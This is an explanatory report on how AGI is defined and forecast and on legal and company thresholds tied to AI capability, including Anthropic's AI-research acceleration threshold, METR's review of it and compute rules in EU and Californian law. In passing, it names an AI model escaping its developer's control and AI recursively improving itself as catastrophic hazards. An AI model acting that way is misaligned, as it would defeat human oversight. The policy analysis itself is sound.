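All eight tests are short, so a system could pass every one and still be unable to remember last week's work or finish a month-long project. Such a system could be far from meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Conversely, a system that did all office work brilliantly but could not control a robot would satisfy the institute's definition and fail the stronger Metaculus question.

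Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026, and people disagree about how close the weaker one is to being resolved. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Ethan Mollick relayed an argument in March that models had met every criterion except the Atari game: GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the SAT. But those are three models, and the question requires one system to meet them all. Companies also rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check how many SAT exams it contained.

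The Turing test causes a different problem, because it could keep the weaker AGI question open for years for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. A chatbot that admits to being an AI, or that lectures a judge who asks how to make a chemical weapon, will fail however capable it is. No one is obliged to organise the test, either. A separate question in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, about when the Loebner Prize would award its silver medal, resolved as "ambiguous".

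Under its more practical rule, the stronger question closes after a public demonstration, a credible statement by a developer that its system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. Greg Brockman's remark that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI would not be enough, because he did not mention the criteria.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain why sites like Metaculus tend to give earlier dates than surveys. A site needs a target that somebody can verify, and such targets are narrower and so easier to reach. The type of average also affects the date. Manifold's market has shown an expected year of 2036 for the same criteria as the stronger Metaculus question. Manifold's figure is a mean, which a few very late forecasts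 can make years later, while the Metaculus figure is a median, so the two groups may disagree less than the dates suggest.

### When every ability has to arrive

Many forecasters start from a list of abilities that AI lacks and estimate when each will arrive. To turn those estimates into a date for AGI, they also need to know how much the abilities depend on the same advances.

Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, and each has a 90% chance of arriving by 2036. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all ten by then is

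0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If a framework requires ten abilities and each has a 90% chance of being achieved, the chance of achieving all ten depends on how they are correlated. If they are fully correlated, so that the same advance brings all of them or none, the chance is 90%. If no two abilities are ever missing in the same possible future, the chance is zero, because each is missing in 10% of futures and those shares add up to 100%.

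The truth probably lies between independence and full correlation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that research goes well, which would give each ability a 98% chance, and a 20% chance that it goes badly, which would give each a 58% chance. Each ability still has a 90% chance overall, and the chance of all ten is

0.8 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.58¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The correlation between abilities can change a forecast date for AGI by years. Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, and the chance that any one of them is still missing after *t* years is 10^(−t/10), which is 10% after ten years. Each ability then has a 50% chance of being present after three years. If the abilities are fully correlated, the whole set also reaches 50% after three years. If they are independent, each must reach about 93% before the set reaches 50%, which takes nearly 12 years. Two forecasters who agree about every ability could therefore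 differ by almost nine years about AGI.

The forecast depends just as much on how many abilities are required. If each of ten abilities independently has a 90% chance of being achieved by 2036, the chance of AGI by then is 35% when all ten are necessary and 93% when any eight are enough.

The evidence on how closely abilities are linked is mixed. AI models' scores on different benchmarks rise together, but the changes that improved mathematics between GPT-4 and GPT-5 did not improve long-term memory storage. Even if models improve at every ability together, they can reach human level in different abilities at very different times.

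### Khoja's bottlenecks

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) makes a forecast from the list of gaps in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Adam Khoja co-authored. It sorts the gaps by the size of the advance each would need: steady research and engineering ("business as usual"), an advance on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024 (a "standard breakthrough"), or one on the scale of the transformer (a "paradigm shift").

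| Gap | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | GPT-5 scored 70.8% on a spatial reasoning test, and people average 88.9%; the best models were barely above chance at judging whether a video was physically possible | Business as usual |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Models did much better on puzzles in words than on the same puzzles in pictures | Business as usual |
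| Auditory processing | A start-up's voice models outperformed those of the leading companies, which suggested that the leaders had not made it a priority | Business as usual |
| Speed | GPT-5 was slower than people at some tasks with images, sound or a computer screen | Business as usual |
| Working memory | GPT-5 scored 59.7% on a test of spatial memory, up from GPT-4o's 38.8% but below the human average | Business as usual |
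| Long-term memory retrieval | GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of questions on SimpleQA, while Claude models did so far less often | Business as usual |
| Long-term memory storage | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | A standard breakthrough |

Khoja and Hiscott thought no gap would need a paradigm shift to close it. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note introducing Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these figures.

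This forecast depends heavily on the gaps being correlated. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to narrow many gaps at once, so they treat six of the seven almost as one. Memory storage is the exception, and the forecast cannot succeed without it. The other nine domains total only 90 points, so a score above 95 requires more than half the marks for memory. If the six gaps had a 90% chance of closing by the end of 2028 and the memory breakthrough had an independent chance of 55%, the joint chance would be about 50%, which is Khoja's figure. The 90% and 55% are invented, but they illustrate why someone who doubts the forecast should look first at memory.

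Yarrow Bouchard (2025) reached a very different conclusion from an overlapping list. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* names hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard considers each a problem in basic science on which language models have made no progress, and thinks AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years. If each of the six problems had a 70% chance of being solved by some date, the chance of solving all six by then would be 12% with independent outcomes and 70% with fully correlated ones.

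Continual learning is on both lists, and nobody disputes that AI systems were weak at it in 2025. Khoja and Hiscott expect it to take one breakthrough, like others of recent years. Bouchard argues that nobody can predict progress in basic science, and that extending a trend without knowing its cause is no better than guessing. That warning is fair, but it applies equally to a confident forecast that six problems will stay unsolved for years.

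Events since then have favoured Khoja and Hiscott on reasoning and weakened Bouchard's claim of no progress. When a commenter objected to that claim in 2025, citing o3's results on the first ARC puzzles, Bouchard replied that those results showed only a tiny amount of generalisation. GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to describe that way. Hallucination looks harder to fix than Khoja and Hiscott expected, since Artificial Analysis found a rate of 51% for Astra on its knowledge benchmark. Nobody has yet given Astra the memory test that matters most to the forecast.

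### How earlier lists have fared

The bet between Marcus and Brundage gives AI systems until the end of 2027 to do at least eight of these ten tasks:

- *within reach of ordinary adults:* follow a new film, understand a new novel, write an accurate short biography or obituary, and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- *at the level of experts:* write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not a programmer;
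- *at the limits of human ability:* write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, were left out so that the result would not depend on advances in robotics. A panel of judges will decide the result. Developers may adapt a system to a task, using about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

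If AI succeeds, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it fails, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage's side breaks even if the probability of success, *p*, satisfies

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p)

which gives *p* ≈ 91%. He would need to be almost that sure of every task. If the tasks were independent and each had a 90% chance, at least eight would succeed with a probability of 93%. With an 80% chance each, the probability falls to 68%.

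The number of tasks in the bet that AI has completed so far is low but disputed. Marcus said at Astra's launch that he knew of none, while Artificial G's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that he credited Astra with one or two. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for the video game task, although commercial games are far more complicated. Astra also converted the Navier–Stokes proof into checkable form, which is relevant to the last task, but that task requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that Marcus had also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He was right by his own count, but he is a party to the bet and the judges have not ruled.

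People who expect slow progress have not always done so well when forecasting from lists of milestones. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu once offered an even bet that no more than one of several milestones would occur by the start of 2026. The milestones included a score above 80% on every task of a well-known knowledge benchmark and a training run on hardware worth $1 billion. Traders in Manifold's prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* at one point gave the pair an 8% chance of winning.

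Forecasts with clearer outcomes have been wrong in both directions. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 well-known public predictions, five of which had a verdict by August. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark.

| Forecast | Result | Error |
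|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2050 (median in Grace and colleagues) | Done in September 2026 | Too slow |
| AI reaches 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by the end of 2030 (median expert) | GPT-5.2 did so on one set of problems soon after the survey closed | Too slow |
| People stay ahead of AI in the number of actions they need in unfamiliar games (ARC Prize) | Astra needed fewer in September 2026 | Too slow |
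| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Done in 2025 | None |
| An OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 (Aidan McLau, 60% likely) | Not done in 2025 | Too fast |
| AI proves theorems as well as the programmer Victor Taelin by the end of 2025 | Not done | Too fast |
| AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Not done | Too fast |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Not done | Too fast |
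| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Not done | Too fast |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Not done, by the Ledger's verdict | Too fast |

Three of these ten forecasts were too slow, six were too fast and one was right. But the balance depends almost entirely on who chose them. The Ledger records the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold. Someone who collected only things that AI was never supposed to do, but then did, would conclude that sceptics are always wrong. That collection would probably omit the household robot that can clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen, because things AI still can't do rarely make news. For a fair count, the forecasts have to be chosen before anyone knows the results.

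Comparing groups of forecasters avoids part of this problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups on 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted an event within six months, listeners should have expected it in six to 18 months. The comparison is better evidence than a list of famous errors, although it covers only one period of fast progress.

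### What definitions do not explain

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differences in definition explain only some of the disagreement about dates. They separate three events that people often conflate: a system first has the ability, businesses start using it, and it begins to change the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. After American factories adopted electricity, manufacturing productivity took two to four decades to rise, though software can spread much faster than electric motors.

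In one example, the RAND report incorrectly says that the survey's question about full automation of labour required economic deployment as well as ability. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only feasibility, so deployment can explain the gap between 2047 and 2116 only if many respondents ignored that instruction. Language models wrote most of the report's text, and the human researchers, who checked it, list conflated concepts among the errors they had to correct.

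People can share a definition and still disagree. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They also cite a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. One quarter of them put it at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. The problems are on a published list, so the experts must have disagreed mainly about progress.

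Individuals' forecasts often mix both kinds of disagreement. Khoja and Hiscott report that in October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put AGI about a decade away. A month earlier, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said that AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027. Someone could believe both, since a system might outthink a prize-winning chemist and still be unable to learn a job over several months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, lists an unclear definition of AGI as a weakness of company leaders' forecasts.

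The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his AI forecast in November 2026, mostly because of progress in AI. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Those advances are new evidence about what AI systems can do, and they would matter under almost any definition of AGI.

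Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. The ten-year gap between 2030 and 2040 overstates their disagreement, because a system could match every expert years before machines took over all work. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That target is closer to Patel's, and Patel's forecast implies better than even odds of matching the experts only a year or two later. They still seem to disagree about progress, but by much less than the ten-year gap suggests.

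The accuracy of short-term forecasts has not settled which side is right about the long term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 about equally well, and the slight advantage of those who expected it later could easily have been chance. Epoch AI contrasts Erdil with Eli Lifland, whose median forecast at the time was about 2031. Epoch AI also notes that better benchmark scores may or may not lead to wider effects on society.

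### Forecasting one ability at a time

Forecasters can instead predict specific abilities that people can observe, without referring to "AGI". In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts to predict the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, at 80% success on METR's tasks. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts learned within weeks that they had probably been too cautious, whereas they might have to wait until 2100 to learn the same about their AGI forecasts.

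Such forecasts can also show how quickly progress is outpacing expectations. By early March 2026, Cotra had concluded that her forecast for the year was too low. METR's collection included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

Forecasting questions take some care to write because some outcomes are harder to judge than others. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) pairs easier and harder versions of the same kind of achievement. The easier mathematical one was to solve the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which several AI systems did in July, with perfect scores overall. One of the harder creative ones was to make an original text adventure from a one-paragraph prompt, with ten hours of play as good as an existing game that the author admires. No system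 had managed this by August. Unlike the Olympiad result, which is a matter of record, success at this task depends on one person's taste.

Detailed criteria can make a forecast easier to settle, even when it concerns a matter of judgment. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave a 40% chance that a system would be able to judge whether a chess player had broken the rule that a player must move a piece they touch. The system would have to miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable explanations in more than 90% of doubtful cases. Khoja also gave a 90% chance that, by the end of March 2027, AI agents would do software tasks of eight hours or more with a 50% success rate. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 met that condition a year early.

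The weakness of this approach is that a list of narrow successes may be of little use to a decision-maker. The Metaculus questions are already specific, yet a system could pass all their tests and still be unable to replace an office worker. The chosen abilities therefore need a clear connection to some consequence. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own, or that automate more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress.

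Surveys could also use conditional questions to measure the correlation that forecasts from lists leave out. A survey could ask how likely it is that, by the end of 2028, an AI assistant will pass a memory test that requires it to apply a user's preferences in a new project a week later, without a reminder, in 95 of 100 trials. It could then ask how likely the assistant would be to complete most of the Remote Labor Index if it passed the test, and how likely if it failed. Forecasters who gave nearly the same answer in both cases would not consider memory the bottleneck, whatever date they gave for AGI.

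## What the disagreement means for legal and safety thresholds

A poor definition of AGI gives a forecaster an unhelpful date, but in a contract or a law it can shift billions of dollars or let a dangerous system go on sale without safeguards. People who write such documents need a *threshold*, which is a level of ability (or a stand-in for one) at which a rule takes effect.

The main options for a threshold are a label, a specific ability and a proxy. A driving rule, for example, could apply to "competent drivers", a label that somebody would have to interpret. It could apply to people who can read a number plate from 20 metres, which is a specific ability. Or it could apply to everyone aged 17 or over. Age is a proxy because it is easy to check and roughly tracks the maturity that lawmakers care about. For AI, "AGI" is the label, helping to make a biological weapon is a specific ability,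 and the computing power used in training is the usual proxy.

### The contract that depended on AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI had built AGI. According to 虎嗅网, this clause was meant to keep something as important as AGI from becoming one company's private property. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) covers what happened to the clause over the next seven years.

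Contrary to 虎嗅网's report, the contract did define AGI, but the definition included no test for whether a system met it. The 36-page agreement became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) shows that the agreement repeated the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word.

OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, but that Microsoft signed anyway because it was so far behind in AI. OpenAI executives later discussed declaring AGI once they released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent would be a narrow system on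 Morris and colleagues' grid, and programming makes up far less than most of the economically valuable work people do.

In 2023 the companies reportedly added a financial test, under which AGI would require systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion in total. Accounts differ on how this test relates to the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an extra condition, which would make AGI harder to declare because a system would have to outperform people and also be able to earn the money. Futurism describes a separate declaration of "sufficient AGI", which would make profit a second route and AGI easier to declare.

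Accountants can apply a profit test, but it measures the market as well as the system. If a rival gave away an equally good model, the profits OpenAI's model could generate would fall even though its abilities had not changed.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and OpenAI published the same terms. In February 2026, the two companies jointly confirmed that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that did not mention AGI.

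| What Microsoft receives | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

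The April announcement makes the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take this to mean that the AGI clause is gone. According to 虎嗅网, Greg Brockman confirmed this in September. When a reporter asked whether his "AGI era" remark was a formal declaration, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement. The companies' announcements confirm the panel and the fixed dates but do not mention the $100 billion test, which rests on press reports of documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

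Both companies might prefer a date to a panel's verdict on AGI because nobody needs an expert to establish that a date has passed. Suppose OpenAI's payments came to $5 billion a year. Under the October terms, if a panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027, OpenAI would have saved $15 billion by the end of 2030, and Microsoft would have lost the same amount. The panel would have had to choose among the disputed definitions, and each company could have hired experts who sincerely believed in the one that suited it.

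Governments can also change a label without changing any threshold. On 29 September 2026 a US executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change the legal definition. In official US usage, the term now covers even spam filters, while Morris and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for systems that outperform every human. A contract or statute that used the word without defining it would risk a lawsuit over its meaning.

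### Company thresholds for specific abilities

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first company policy that linked safeguards to dangerous abilities. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. None of these frameworks needs a definition of AGI to work. The table compares two kinds of threshold in three companies' frameworks.

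| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | AI that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Includes a threshold for helping to produce novel weapons | AI progress at twice the baseline pace, or a model that could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025 | *High*: meaningful help for a novice in making a known weapon. *Critical*: enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new one | *High*: as useful as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. *Critical*: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
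| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025 | Enough help to attackers with low or medium resources to add severe expected harm | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, or full automation of any AI research team's work at a similar cost |

These thresholds can classify the same facts differently, as definitions of AGI do. Suppose AI doubled a company's rate of progress. That could meet Anthropic's threshold and perhaps Google DeepMind's, depending on what "substantially" means. It might also meet OpenAI's High level, but it would fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. Two companies with the same speed-up could therefore report different levels of danger, and a reader would have to compare the threshold definitions to find out why.

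### How Anthropic's research threshold came to be met

AI that speeds up AI research matters because better models can speed up the research further, leaving people less and less time to check each model before the next arrives.

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times. In March 2025 it split an earlier version in two, one part for fully automating entry-level research and the other for a dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but explained that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It replaced the whole policy later that month. In April it clarified that "doubling" referred to the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

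The clarification makes a large difference. Suppose researchers spend half the time needed for each advance on their own work and half waiting for computers to finish experiments. If AI doubles the speed of their own work, that work takes a quarter of the original total time, and the waiting time stays the same. Each advance then takes 75% as long, so progress is only a third faster.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions of the current rule. A year must bring as much progress as two years would at the baseline pace. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computers, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would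 bring even greater acceleration. The rule applies whether the company observes the doubling or expects it.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

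METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. It calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

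METR's criticism of the wording is fair, because "less than two" conceals how close the estimate is to 2. If the typical error in an estimate of 1.97 is 0.2, there is about a 44% chance that the true figure is above 2, assuming that errors in either direction are equally likely. Anthropic's verdict may still have been right. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

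*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, in a wider assessment on the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR also estimated that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This does not settle whether Anthropic met its own rule, because METR used a different baseline. AI was already helping researchers during METR's comparison period, whereas Anthropic's rule compares the pace with progress made with little help from AI.

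On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. On 10 November, the company told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

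The case for acting on expectations is strong. Any benchmark shows faster progress only after the research that caused it, and Anthropic acknowledged to investors that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards. Suppose the evidence arrives three months late and new safeguards take another six months to install. If the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, that length will grow more than fivefold over those nine months.

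But outsiders cannot check an expectation the way they can check a measurement. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redactions included forecasts for future models, which readers would need to judge whether the expected acceleration meets the threshold. Anthropic's reason may be a good one, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the problem that the threshold addresses, but the public still has to take much of the verdict on trust.

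### Training compute in European and Californian law

Lawmakers have mostly avoided this difficulty by using a proxy. A developer knows how much computing power, or *compute*, it will use before training starts. Compute is usually given as the total number of arithmetic operations, and for a language model a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

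The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two tiers for general models. A *general-purpose AI model* "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not list these tasks or set a human baseline for "competently", whereas Morris and colleagues require a competent system to match the median skilled adult.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, even above that figure, because its abilities are too narrow. A model like GPT-3 would qualify, since it produces text and OpenAI trained it in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations. The legal standard for generality is therefore much lower than any definition of AGI, except perhaps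 that of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The upper tier covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. These have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. Developers in this tier must test their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

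California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher. It defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This definition again requires generality, because a foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general output and adapt to many tasks. The heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers *catastrophic risk*, meaning a serious risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few named hazards, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control.

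Llama-3.1-405B's training compute is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and below the Californian threshold of 10²⁶. No experiment has found that danger begins at either number, so the gap reflects a choice about how many developers each law should reach.

Compute has other faults as a proxy. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold. Models can also gain ability without further training, through a better harness or extra reasoning at the time of use. A better harness raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, for example. A count of operations also doesn't distinguish knowledge of poetry from knowledge of viruses.

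These faults are tolerable when regulators use the threshold to choose whom to examine. They are much more serious if a regulator treats a model below the threshold as safe, or one above it as dangerous. Both laws use compute mainly to decide which developers must look for risks, and rely on closer investigation to establish what a particular model can do.

### Dangerous abilities without general intelligence

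Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of dangerous AI separately from AGI. *Pandemic AI* can engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens. *Cyberwarfare AI* can plan and carry out complex campaigns against critical infrastructure such as power grids. *Recursive AI* can run the entire cycle of AI research by itself and create much more advanced systems.

A system could be dangerous without full marks on all ten domains in "A Definition of AGI". A system with perfect scores in knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and zero in the other six, would have an AGI score of 40 out of 100. It could still greatly help someone with bad intentions, because that person would supply the abilities it lacked.

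Suppose a hostile group has an 80% chance of obtaining equipment, a 70% chance of doing the laboratory work and a 1% chance of solving a hard design problem. If it needs all three, and they are independent, its chance of success is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.56%

A system that raised only the last figure to 50% would raise the group's chance to 28%. The system's inability to remember last week's conversation would not matter, because the people could remember it. Judging a system by its weakest ability is a suitable way to decide whether it can replace a person, but the wrong way to decide what it adds to a person's abilities.

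Recursive AI is different because it would work without people to fill its gaps, so poor memory or poor judgment about which experiments to run could hold it back. But the danger may begin before AI can work alone, since Anthropic's threshold concerns how much AI speeds up research that people still direct.

### The case against narrow thresholds

A list of dangerous abilities protects only against the dangers its writers thought of, and companies disagree about which abilities to include. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracked and left it to other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Depending on whether manipulation is a serious danger, either OpenAI's framework has a gap or Google DeepMind is spending effort on the wrong thing.

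Several modest abilities, each below any threshold, can also be dangerous together. A model that can write convincing messages, imitate voices and operate a bank's website might combine these abilities to run a fraud that no evaluator had tested for. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers catastrophic risks, and the company relies on its usage rules and its research on social effects for other risks. That helps only if someone involved in those other efforts is responsible for noticing new kinds of harm.

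The best argument for keeping some measure of general ability in the rules is that a system able to do almost anything a person can do could probably also do harmful things that nobody had listed. But a full definition of AGI would be a poor threshold, because a system that is strong at some tasks and weak at others could do a great deal of damage before meeting it.

A lower bar for generality, like the one in the European law, works better because it brings a broadly capable model under scrutiny even if the model doesn't match people at everything. Tests for known dangers can then determine which safeguards the model needs, and incident reports can reveal dangers that the tests left out.

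### Who writes, certifies and changes a definition

People who define AGI often have a stake in whether a system qualifies. 虎嗅网 remarks that the people who set the standard are also the ones taking the exam. The remark is about four definitions, three of them from AI companies, and it overlooks university researchers and nonprofits. It is much more accurate for thresholds that have consequences.

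Aguilera Briones proposes an audit for such cases. Besides grading a definition's content, a government would ask who wrote it, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it. If the author profits from the definition, that counts against using it as a public standard, even though it doesn't make the definition false. The same concern would arise if a car maker wrote its own crash test.

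| Threshold | Who wrote it | Who decides whether AI has reached it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause before October 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI | Both companies together |
| AGI clause from October 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Both companies together |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold | Anthropic | Anthropic, with some outside review | Anthropic |
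| EU systemic risk tier | EU lawmakers | The developer reports its compute and the Commission rules on disputes | The Commission can change the compute figure |
| SB 53 frontier model | California's legislature | The developer, from its compute records | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

The AGI clause is the clearest example of the conflict of interest. OpenAI could have freed itself from obligations by declaring AGI, while Microsoft had strong reasons to resist. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). An independent panel would have reduced the problem of one company deciding for itself whether it had achieved AGI, but the two companies still controlled the definition the panel would apply.

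Anthropic has reasons to want either verdict on whether it has met a threshold. If it has not, it avoids the cost of extra safeguards. But in November 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company whose research is speeding up might attract investors as well as alarm them. Neither motive shows that Anthropic's verdict was wrong, though together they are a reason to want a second opinion.

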